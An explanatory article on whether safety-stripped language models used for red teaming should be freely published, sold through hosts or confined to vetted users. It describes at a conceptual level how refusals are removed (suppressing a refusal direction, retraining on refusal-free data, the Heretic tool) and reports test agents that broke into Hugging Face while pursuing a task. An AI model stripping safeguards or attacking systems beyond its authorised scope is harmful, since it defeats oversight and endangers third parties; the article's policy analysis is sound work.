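# Governing safety-stripped language models kept for offensive red teaming

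## What a safety-stripped model is and why red teams keep one

A safety-stripped language model is one altered so that it no longer refuses the requests its developer trained it to refuse. Red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, keep such models because an ordinary model will often decline to help with an attack, even when the owner has agreed to it. Because a stripped model helps a criminal just as readily, people disagree over who should be allowed to hold, share, sell or publish one.

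### Weights, capability and willingness

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR report, likens them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Developers set the weights by training the model. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast body of writing, and it picks up much of what that writing contains, including information about chemistry and software flaws. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text someone gives it and has no settled habit of following or refusing instructions.

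Further training turns the base model into an assistant. The model learns from examples and ratings to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. NPR describes legions of workers who teach models when and how to say no. Trained models still answer some harmful requests, occasionally because a user has recast them as a poem, and refuse some innocent ones. Rewording a request to get past a refusal is called a jailbreak. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights and has to work again in each conversation, whereas the effect of stripping lasts across conversations.

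Refusal training comes late in a model's training and mostly changes what the model does with knowledge it already has. People in the field therefore separate capability, what a model can do, from willingness, what it agrees to do. A model may be able to write working attack code but refuse, or it may agree and write code that doesn't work. Stripping changes willingness and cannot make a weak model more capable, so the most dangerous stripped model is the most capable one that somebody has managed to strip.

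A model's willingness to answer harmful queries does not depend on its weights alone. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) measures willingness as the share of harmful queries that the model answers, and reports that Grok 4 refused far more of them when the company put its refusal policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words. Companies that run models for the public can also filter requests and close accounts. These safeguards are not part of the weights. Anyone can download, run and change the parameters of an open-weight model, and whoever does so writes the system prompt and decides whether to use a filter. The only safeguard left is the refusals trained into the weights, which stripping removes.

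### How refusals come out

There are broadly two ways to strip a model's safety training. One is to train the model further on material that rewards compliance or has had every refusal removed. The other, called abliteration (a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration"), is to edit the weights directly, without retraining. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of such models in cybercrime, describes weight editing as the cheaper method. Models stripped either way spread easily. Other people compress them to fit smaller machines or merge them with other models, and the resulting models usually still lack the refusals.

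Abliteration grew out of research into how refusal works. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. As a model processes a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers internally, and a "direction" is a pattern in those numbers that can be strong or weak. In each model, the researchers found a single direction that controlled refusal. When they suppressed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, with little loss of other abilities by the researchers' own measure. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, which shows that the pattern drives refusal and does not merely accompany it. One model, asked for the health benefits of yoga, replied that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers took their result as a sign of how "defenseless" open chat models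 then were.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety refusals were close to one another and further from those for refusals where the model lacked an ability or the request was too vague. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing what it should and refusing what it shouldn't. The study attributes this to a core of refusal features shared across categories, plus others that shape the style of a particular refusal. It also found that some components of refusal survive when a single direction is removed. The 2024 paper therefore described the mechanism too simply, though it seems to have been roughly right about the weakness.

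Recognising harm may also be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes 2025 work in which Zhao and colleagues found different internal signals for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed active. Stripped models may behave the same way, though this is a guess from a related case. If they do, a stripped model could detect that a request is harmful and still answer it.

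The biggest change since 2024 is that people without specialist skills can now strip a model. Heretic, a free program by the late developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, automates abliteration. NPR reports that it requires almost no work from the user and can finish in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job once required a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400 could now do it. Alice sells protection against such threats, so Schwartz has a commercial interest in the claim. A laptop at that price can also hold only a small model, and the largest open-weight models need server hardware just to run, so the need for skill has fallen more broadly than the need for expensive hardware.

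### Four things called "uncensored"

News reports, sellers and some researchers use "uncensored" for models with quite different histories. Lin and colleagues apply it to any model without proper content filtering and ethical safeguards. That definition is sensible for a survey but a poor basis for a rule. It covers at least four kinds of model.

A *stripped model* is a model whose refusals have been removed. It nearly always starts as an open-weight stock model, meaning the model as its developer released it. The person who strips it usually has no connection with the developer.

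A *helpful-only model* comes from the developer itself, which trains it to follow instructions without training it to refuse, normally to test internally what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) reports testing several helpful-only snapshots alongside versions that had been through broad safety training. It describes the snapshots as having safeguards and other harmlessness training removed, so even developers' own usage doesn't clearly distinguish models that were never trained to refuse from models whose refusals were removed.

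A *permissive variant* refuses less in one field, such as cybersecurity, but keeps some limits. Its developer offers it to approved users. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, covers its general-access models. Anthropic writes that some models built for specialised uses "don't fully fit" the document. A specialised model isn't necessarily more permissive, but this is an example of a developer setting different rules for different customers.

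A *base model* has not been trained to refuse. Lin and colleagues therefore count Mistral-7B-v0.1 as uncensored, although nobody removed safety training from it. Its more than 19 million downloads are the most striking figure in their study. They also discuss Nous-Capybara, which its makers built from the same base model using data without refusals. It is in effect a helpful-only model that anyone can download.

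These distinctions affect which models a rule covers. A ban on removing safeguards would not cover Nous-Capybara, because it never had any. A ban on models that lack safeguards would cover every published base model, including those that researchers use to build safer ones. The argument about red teaming mostly concerns the stripped model, since it is the only one of the four that an outsider can make from someone else's refusing model.

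### Two kinds of red teaming

"Red teaming" has two senses, and stripped models serve both.

In the older sense of red teaming, the target is a computer network. Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to learn whether an outsider could break into the server that runs its appointments. The tester works out what software the server uses, looks up known flaws in it, and then tries to show that one of them can be used to break in, because the hospital can't tell from a long list of possible flaws which to repair first. That last step needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to make a system do something its owner did not intend. A stock model may explain the flaw but refuse to write the exploit, because the tester's request looks the same as a thief's. The tester's work is lawful because of a contract, but the model has no way to check it, and a thief can claim to have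 one too.

In the newer sense, the target is an AI model. A bank about to open a customer chatbot wants to know whether anyone can talk it into disclosing another person's account details or coaching a fraud. The red team needs several thousand hostile prompts, varied in wording and as nasty as those real abusers would write, and a second model can produce them far faster than people can. But refusal training discourages models from writing such prompts. When the attacking model refuses, the test leaves out those attacks, and the omissions will tend to be in the worst subjects, where the bank most needs an answer. A softened prompt does more damage than a refused one, because the chatbot passes and nobody notices that the test was easy.

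The two examples show why a refusing model would be a poor tool for a tester, and why assuring the model that the work is authorised does not resolve the issue. They do not show that red teams need a *stripped* model. Patient rewording might be enough for the hospital job, and a permissive variant might be better at it.

### Who holds these models, and what a holder can do

Developers hold helpful-only versions of their own models. Publicly funded evaluators work with stripped models. NPR reports that in April 2026 a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security demonstrated abliterated models to members of the House of Representatives. Samuel Hunter, the consortium's director of academic research, said law enforcement may use modified models to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Security firms also use them, and Schwartz named cybersecurity research and catching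 "bad actors" as legitimate uses. Hosting services and private individuals have stripped models too. Individuals who run one at home need no internet connection, and neither the developer nor anyone else can see what they ask it to do.

Every holder has the same four options for the model. It can keep the model in house, in which case outsiders can reach it only through theft, a leak or a careless employee. It can give vetted access, in which case the model stays on the host's servers and the host checks each user's identity and purpose first. It can sell hosted access more widely, in which case the host still has the technical means to log, limit or end use but knows less about the customers. Or it can publish the weights, after which it has no control over how the model is used.

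Two of these choices have visible markets. Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup named after the method, sells hosted access. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that the startup launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards at the end of August. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 with open weights that same month. On its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, Abliteration markets its service for both AI red teaming and cybersecurity. It offers customers audits and lets them set their own rules, and it promises to retain no data by default. That promise will appeal to businesses with confidential information, but a host that keeps no records gives up part of the oversight that hosting makes possible.

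Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, hosts most published weights and listed thousands of safety-stripped models in 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found in November that the platform had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stayed up. Taking a model down stops new downloads from that page but doesn't remove the copies people already have.

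The developer of the stock model, rather than the holder of the stripped version, decides whether to publish the weights. Once the weights are public, anyone with the skill and hardware can produce a stripped version, so a rule that binds only careful security firms may change very little.

### Marginal risk and the points in dispute

The effect of such a rule depends on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond the harm people could already do without it. Estimating it means comparing the expected harm with and without the release, so the answer depends heavily on what is already available. If a firm publishes a stripped version of a small model that already has twenty stripped versions online, a criminal gains almost nothing. If it instead publishes a stripped model far more capable than any previously available without refusals, the criminal may gain a great deal.

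Comparing a release with what people "could already do" has two complications. First, the baseline moves. Each release becomes part of it, so a long series of releases can add up to a large harm even if each one looked negligible beside the last. The baseline also rises as open-weight models improve. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that these models are getting "almost as good as frontier models", as Stokel-Walker reports. Second, the same comparison applies to benefits. If a red team could do its work with a stock model or a permissive variant, a stripped one adds little to defence, even if it feels useful.

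Some people would leave stripped models freely available, others would confine them to vetted users under a host's control, and others would put legal limits on distribution and sale. They disagree about how much a stripped model can do in tests, how far people have misused the ones already published, and whether defenders need them at all. They also draw different lessons from older attack tools, especially exploit frameworks, the toolkits that testers and criminals both use to run exploits and control compromised machines. That history includes coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling a vendor about a flaw and giving it time to fix it before publishing. It also includes the fight over export controls on "intrusion software", the term in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among states, for software that evades monitoring or defeats protections in order to take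 data or run outside instructions. The remaining disputes are about what current law and platform rules can cover, and whether those who keep stripped models can stop them from getting out.

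## The case for making stripped models freely available

People who favour free availability think anyone should be able to make, keep, publish or sell a stripped model without saying who they are or what they want it for. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the abliteration program Heretic, regarded a language model as a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine. He told NPR that criminal use of such systems is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". He also did not think stripping made a model sinister, telling Stokel-Walker that it only "turns a model into an answering machine".

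In 2023, Eric Hartford released Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, which he had trained on data without refusals. He had made a similar point earlier, saying in 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* that "the information is already in the base model." Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing behind Dolphin, another of his models, so the position had wealthy backers early on. Hartford was right that stripping adds no knowledge, but someone who steals a stripped model still gains, because it will answer requests that the original would refuse.

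The search engine comparison has a similar weakness. A search engine finds pages that other people wrote, whereas a model writes new text and code to suit the person asking. Samuel Hunter, the counterterrorism researcher, told NPR that some stripped models cheerfully encourage a user who proposes building a bomb. Some sellers also advertise stripped models as agents, which go beyond answering questions and use software tools to carry out a series of steps. Weidmann could have accepted all this and still called the model a tool, like Metasploit, an exploit framework that anyone can download. But calling something a tool doesn't settle who should have it, because the law treats kitchen knives and dynamite differently.

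### Power and permission

Weidmann also objected that a "very small set of entities", meaning the big AI companies, decides what a model may discuss, and he called their refusal training "censorship". If platforms and governments suppressed stripped models, he argued, the companies would still have their own unrestricted ones. He told NPR that this arrangement "will lock in power structures forever". In May 2026 he was working to keep Heretic available in case platforms such as Hugging Face took abliterated models down.

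Weidmann was right that developers keep helpful-only models for themselves. Free distribution of stripped models would narrow the gap only partly, because the public can strip only models whose weights developers have published. In the spring of 2026 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the International AI Safety Report that NPR cites. Whether that gap grows or shrinks depends mainly on whether developers keep releasing weights. Free distribution also runs largely through Hugging Face. The chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of the platform, which Stokel-Walker mentions, gives control of the public's main source to one of the powerful companies that worried Weidmann.

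In July 2026, while Hugging Face was investigating an attack on its own systems, a leading American model's guardrails hindered the work, and the security team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that during an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" or flagging your account. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said. He added that attackers respect no guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities, and that open source is the fastest way to get them to everyone, "not just the biggest companies".

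A defender who depends on a host can lose access to a model through no fault of their own, whereas no outside party can switch off a model that runs on the defender's own machines. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports of a jailbreak in Fable's cybersecurity guardrails. The block was temporary, but a security team that had built its work around either model would have had to find another at short notice.

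Delangue's business is built on open models, so he has an obvious interest here. He was also talking about open-weight models in general, and nothing in Forlini's account suggests that Hugging Face had stripped GLM 5.2 before using it. His experience is good evidence for having a capable model that no outsider can turn off, but weaker evidence for publishing models that refuse nothing, since an unmodified model seems to have been enough.

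### Privacy, replication and small teams

Suppose a security tester working for a hospital finds an unpatched flaw in its appointments server. To ask a hosted model about the flaw, she has to describe it to another company, which her contract may forbid. If she runs the model on her own laptop, she doesn't have to share the description with anyone.

Researchers have a different reason to want the file itself, which is to keep their experiments repeatable. A host can change or retire a model at any time, but a downloaded copy stays the same. This matters for work on bias, simulations of how people behave and red teaming, all of which sometimes need a model to produce what its refusal training suppresses.

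Small teams worry that vetting programmes will exclude them, because such programmes have to ask for some proof of identity and purpose. A large security firm can send contracts and has staff to fill in the forms, but a student or a volunteer who maintains free software may have a good purpose and no paperwork to prove it. Some people who build stripping tools go further and say that whoever deploys a model should decide how it behaves, whatever their size.

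Much of this supports open weights rather than the distribution of stripped copies. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a project that measures how much more dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards, credits open-weight models with benefits for privacy and democratisation, and treats the ease of modifying them as both their core advantage and the source of the risk. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, the researcher Rambhatla calls such models "essential to AI research and accountability". Rambhatla's team had just built a tool for testing how well safeguards survive tampering, and concluded that today's defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe. One can accept both points without wanting anyone to publish a model already stripped of its safeguards.

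The hospital's tester needs a private model that doesn't refuse her requests, but she can download a stock model and strip it herself. Her need for privacy is therefore a reason to let her make and keep a stripped model, but a weaker reason for anyone to publish one.

Replication is a better argument for sharing. Two people who strip the same stock model may produce slightly different versions, so repeating an experiment exactly requires the same altered file. Still, a researcher can send that file to colleagues without releasing it publicly. Stokel-Walker found that one Hugging Face user already requires people to accept conditions before downloading an abliterated version of GLM-5.3. This doesn't vet them, but it shows that publishers have options between secrecy and open release.

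Small teams probably gain the most from ready-made copies, because a team without a machine-learning specialist can skip stripping the model and checking the result. To run the largest models, however, a small team still needs somebody else's hardware, even when the weights are free.

### The substitution argument

All these arguments say that free availability does some good. The substitution argument says that restricting it would prevent very little harm, and it is probably the one that does the most work in the dispute. It goes roughly like this:

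1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can call the copies back.
2. Removing the refusals takes minutes and very little skill, a point that Akerman's *Intelligence Alert*, a law firm's warning about Heretic, also makes.
3. A criminal who wants a stripped model can therefore make one, even if nobody shares one.
4. A rule against sharing won't deter someone who is already planning a crime, but a security firm with lawyers will obey it.
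5. The rule therefore takes stripped models away from honest users and leaves most criminals where they were.

If this argument is right, the marginal risk of one more stripped copy is close to zero. Consistent with the second step, Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to NPR. An anecdote supports the third step. When someone on a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, another user recommended Heretic, a tool for stripping models, rather than a model that was already stripped.

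Step three is weak because people who can strip a model won't necessarily do it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves. But he distinguished that from giving everyone the finished models on a mass scale, and he called an open library of them "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Plenty of people who would download a file won't install a program and run it, even if it takes ten minutes. *What does abliteration actually cost* concludes that an average person can get a model that doesn't refuse by downloading one that somebody else has already altered. If that is the usual route, closing it would stop some people, though it is much harder to find out how many of them would have done any harm.

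If stripping a model really takes a few minutes, a ban on sharing stripped copies would delay a competent red team by only a few minutes. Supporters of free release therefore can't call such a ban a heavy burden on professionals while also arguing that stripping is trivial for criminals. They have a much stronger case against a ban on *making* or *holding* stripped models, which would take the tool away from every law-abiding tester while criminals kept using it at home unobserved. The case against a ban on sharing alone depends on the people who would download a stripped model but wouldn't make one. They include volunteers and small firms as well as impulsive or unskilled offenders, and nobody seems to have counted either group.

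The substitution argument is strongest for small models, where a stripped copy adds little danger anyway, and weaker for the most capable ones, which don't fit on consumer hardware.

The people who understand the method best disagree with one another. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 work on the refusal direction is the scientific basis for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn."

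### Abliteration.ai

Abliteration.ai, the startup behind the hosted, stripped GLM-5.3, has built a business on the case for free availability. It says the model, called abliterated-model-large-v2, does the offensive security work and agent testing that other models refuse. A co-founder who goes by Devon said the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by modelling bad actors, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. The argument is that defenders learn whether an attack would work by reproducing it, and every refusal delays them without delaying the attacker.

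Wright reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, many users complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. These users were potential customers for Abliteration.ai. Switching to its service is also easy, because a business that already uses OpenAI's or Anthropic's interface can keep its software and change the web address it calls.

A spokesperson told Wright that the model won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and it can't produce images or video. SC Media adds that the company was working on preventing violence. So even a company that advertises AI that "doesn't say no" accepts that a host should refuse some things. It allows much more than Anthropic does, but a small set of people still decides what is acceptable, which is what Weidmann complained about.

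Beyond those limits, customers write their own rules. The company's slogan is "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned.", and its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, describes a filter that can allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request and send the reason to the customer's own logs. In one demonstration, the filter allows a request for attack code against a known flaw because it matches a policy on authorised security work. A bank could use the filter to control what its staff request, but it would not stop a customer who is a thief, because customers set their own policies.

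That makes identity checks important, but the company had not yet put robust identity verification in place at launch, SC Media reports. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) gives a price that almost any individual could pay. In October the company released a cheaper version, in the same week that researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright, 2026) called it the worst possible time. A model that doesn't refuse requests might have been useful to defenders rushing to patch their sites, but also to the people attacking them.

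Several of the arguments for free availability don't fit this business. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) explains that the company doesn't offer the altered weights for download. Customers send their prompts to the company's servers and have to trust its promise that it retains nothing by default. Researchers can't keep a fixed copy of a model, and the company could close their accounts at any time. The service does offer speed and convenience. But Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026), a Portuguese report, points out that sparing customers the huge downloads and specialised chips also makes abuse easier. Those same requirements make a large model hard to strip at home, so the substitution argument supports a hosted service much less than it supports posting a small model online.

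A seller can still make the simpler argument that if it doesn't sell a stripped model, somebody else will. This is partly right. When the model launched, the investor and podcast host Ejaaz Amahadeen warned, as Wright reports, of a grey market in companies selling jailbroken versions of other firms' models. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* now advertises stripped versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from several providers and switches among them automatically, so a customer might not notice if one provider shut down. Closing a single seller might therefore achieve little, but a rule could cover all of them at once. Commercial hosts need servers and a way to take payment, which makes them easier to find than a person with a copy of the model. Such a rule would still miss hosts in countries that didn't adopt it and anyone running a copy at home.

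## The case for vetted access under a host's control

A model can't distinguish an authorised tester's request from a thief's, so it must refuse both or help both. Supporters of vetted access therefore want the host to check who each user is and monitor how they use the model. The host can ask for identification, keep records and close accounts.

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme built on this reasoning, and warned that its models' safeguards might get in the way of legitimate security work. That April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out the full argument that "risk isn't defined by the model alone", because it also depends on who the user is and how much access they have. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying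 who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

Vetting can do most for the strongest American models, because outsiders can't download and strip them.

### Tiers and identity checks

OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating break-ins, and approved users get fewer refusals from some of OpenAI's general-purpose models. Daybreak Red is for authorised offensive work: penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weak points), red teaming and writing exploits to prove that a flaw is real. It reduces refusals on more of the general-purpose models than Blue does, and it gives access to permissive variants trained for security work. Red users need separate approval for the newest variant, GPT-6 Cyber.

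Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, prove their identity and register a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in. OpenAI turns off sign-in by password and by emailed or texted codes for these accounts, so a stolen password can't be used to sign in. An organisation must describe its security work and what it wants the model for. If it gets GPT-6 Cyber, its requests must also come from network addresses it has listed in advance.

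Even after approval, reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them for particular staff or projects, and users may still have to turn them on for each request. This prevents a security firm from accidentally giving its accountants a model that will write exploits.

Customers may not resell or share their access, or build it into a product for outsiders. They may test someone else's system if its owner has explicitly authorised them. The hospital's tester could therefore use Daybreak on the hospital's server but couldn't give the hospital a login.

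OpenAI has made an exception to the resale rule for selected security companies. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* reported in June that a new partner programme would let them use GPT-5.5, with reduced refusals, in products and services for their customers. By August the partners included Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* explains that partners don't pass their access to the model on to clients. The programme extends the benefit to organisations that would never apply themselves, but OpenAI has to rely on its partners to know their customers.

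### One request at each level

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same request at the three levels of access that existed in May. The request involves a publicly documented flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Suppose the hospital's appointments server has that flaw, and the tester wants to show that an outsider could use it to get in.

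Asking ordinary GPT-5.5 for a working exploit triggers either a refusal or a warning that the chat may pose a cybersecurity risk. The model offers to write a scanner that checks the server's software version, or rules for spotting an attack in its logs. These would help the hospital's own staff, but they wouldn't show whether anyone could break in.

For an approved tester, the same model, GPT-5.5, provides the exploit, builds a deliberately vulnerable practice server, and writes instructions, so she can demonstrate the flaw on her own machine. If she asks the model to run the exploit against a live address, it declines and offers a safer way to check whether systems she owns are exposed.

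GPT-5.5-Cyber, the permissive variant, also complies with that request. In OpenAI's example, it wrote a program to attack the live address, tested it on the practice server and reported that it had broken in.

The example prompt names a target but doesn't mention a client, a contract or permission, and the printed reply includes no question about them. OpenAI had already decided to trust the user when it approved the account. Because this approach checks the person, a tester with a valid contract for the hospital could still enter the address of the clinic next door. OpenAI's terms forbid that and its monitoring might catch it, but the identity check would not. OpenAI seems to recognise the problem, since it writes that broader access will require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

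OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published in August, compares the tiers by how often each model answered a set of advanced attack requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws together. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading general model, answered 1.5% of them, and 2.0% for a customer with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3%, and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, answered 95.0%.

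Blue access removes the filters that OpenAI runs around GPT-5.6 Sol, but compliance rises only from 1.5% to 2.0%, so nearly all the remaining refusals must come from the model's own training. Blue access is enough for plenty of defensive work but would be almost useless to a red team for requests like these. The test is OpenAI's own, and it measures how often the model complies, not whether the code works. GPT-5.6-Cyber's 95% compliance rate would presumably be the same for a thief who had got through the vetting.

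### What stays blocked

In May OpenAI said its safeguards would still block approved defenders from stealing credentials, deploying malware, exploiting third parties' systems, and hiding or keeping a foothold on a compromised machine. Its August examples make those limits look less firm. In one, GPT-5.5-Cyber refused a request for a tool that gets past a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the same request, and OpenAI presented the answer as an improvement.

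A tester might need such a tool to show a client what an intruder could take from an employee's laptop, but it would be equally useful for stealing credentials. So the limits at the Red tier depend less on what the code does than on why somebody wants it. The programme's rules ban even "dual-use" work when a user has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or goes beyond it. OpenAI says some safeguards can still apply at the Red tier, but its public description doesn't list them, so an applicant can't tell in advance where a job might be blocked.

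### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released four permissive variants for cybersecurity between April and November 2026.

| Variant | Released in 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April | Refuses less, and can analyse compiled software without its source code |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | May, with an update in June | Refuses less than GPT-5.5; the June update also makes it more capable |
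| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August | Answers most advanced attack requests, with extra training in exploit development |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November | Finds and exploits flaws better, with training to stay within an authorised scope |

The variants began as versions of ordinary models that refused fewer requests, and have since become more specialized. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, it said the model was not meant to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. The June update scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known flaws, according to Axios, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6-Cyber then beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits. But the general model did best on a harder exploit test under the standard limits, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports of the flaws it found. The hospital's tester might well want both models,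 since she has to give her client a report.

*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. The Linux exploits could let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it. A similar study with GPT-5.6 Sol in July produced less than a fifth as many.

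OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber and the general model it is based on, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical, the top level of its cybersecurity risk scale. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security laboratory, found the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests. Much of the benefit of approval is therefore still that the model refuses fewer requests, but the underlying capability has grown a great deal since April, which makes approving the wrong person more dangerous.

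OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the new variant as staying "within the scope that researchers set". The company had a particular reason to work on this, because in July agents running in its test environments broke into Hugging Face while pursuing a task. It built a test for GPT-6 Cyber based partly on that incident. The model gets a difficult assignment surrounded by other services that are deliberately easy to break into, and attacking any of them counts as a violation. Riley reports that, without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added the instructions, it saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

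A red team's contract to attack one server gives it no right to attack neighbouring servers, even by accident. Removing a model's safeguards does not train it to stay within that limit.

### Watching the use

After granting a customer access, OpenAI runs automated checks for suspicious activity. *Cybersecurity checks* explains that a customer whose activity crosses certain thresholds may temporarily lose access while the company reviews it. If the customer has given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend one user after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation. Customers can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day period ends.

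OpenAI concedes that the checks may occasionally flag legitimate work. If a firm is halfway through a two-week test of a hospital, losing its model for several days could ruin the test. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face had this kind of interruption in mind when he argued for models that defenders can run themselves. Separate identifiers limit the damage, but the firm still depends on somebody else's judgement.

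Monitoring also conflicts with the confidentiality that the hospital may expect. Daybreak approval from OpenAI doesn't include zero data retention, under which the company stores none of a customer's prompts or answers. In April, OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might come with limits on such "no-visibility uses". Customers who have zero data retention face additional checks that can block individual requests. Abliteration.ai promises to retain nothing by default, which suits the hospital better but is even more useful to a criminal.

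Some evidence suggests that honest users benefit from vetted access. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. He was an early customer whom OpenAI chose to quote at the launch, so his experience may not be typical. But he also credited the reduction in unnecessary refusals, the benefit people usually claim for stripped models.

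### Separate models at Anthropic

Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with guardrails on cybersecurity and restricted a second model, Mythos 5, to approved users. No prompt can give an unapproved user access to Mythos 5. This arrangement disadvantages users of the public model, as complaints about Fable 5's refusals show.

The arrangement also depends on the guardrails of the public model, Fable 5. In June, the US government blocked both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a reported weakness in Fable 5, and approved users of Mythos 5 lost their access.

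Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Shao describes Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted users, as a way to reach capabilities that public models might block. Riley reports that in October the company rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program around three tiers of access. Google goes further in one respect, because its Fairwind Program offers vetted defenders the frontier model Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails, instead of a separately trained permissive variant.

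All three companies keep the weights to themselves. If a host discovers that it has approved a criminal, it can close the account, and the criminal keeps only what they have already learned or built.

### When the weights become public

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted partners tested the model. During that time, Z.ai could choose who used the full model and end the arrangement if something went wrong. It could do neither after it published the weights, and Abliteration.ai was soon selling its safety-stripped version.

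The delay may still have been worthwhile. Early testers can tell the developer about a dangerous ability while there is still time to change the model or cancel the release. They can also use the model to look for flaws in important software and begin repairs before attackers have the same tool. The benefit depends on how quickly people act. Two weeks is long enough to run tests and write some patches, but many organisations take longer than that to install them.

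After a model's weights are published, a host can still vet people who lack the hardware to run it themselves, but anyone who has enough computing power, or finds someone willing to sell it, can bypass the host.

Vetting access to a closed model is more valuable, but that value also fades as open-weight models catch up. OpenAI writes that defenders have "a narrowing window to prepare", and wants trusted defenders to have its best models before attackers can use similar ones at scale. On this view, vetted access gives defenders time, which they have to use to fix security flaws.

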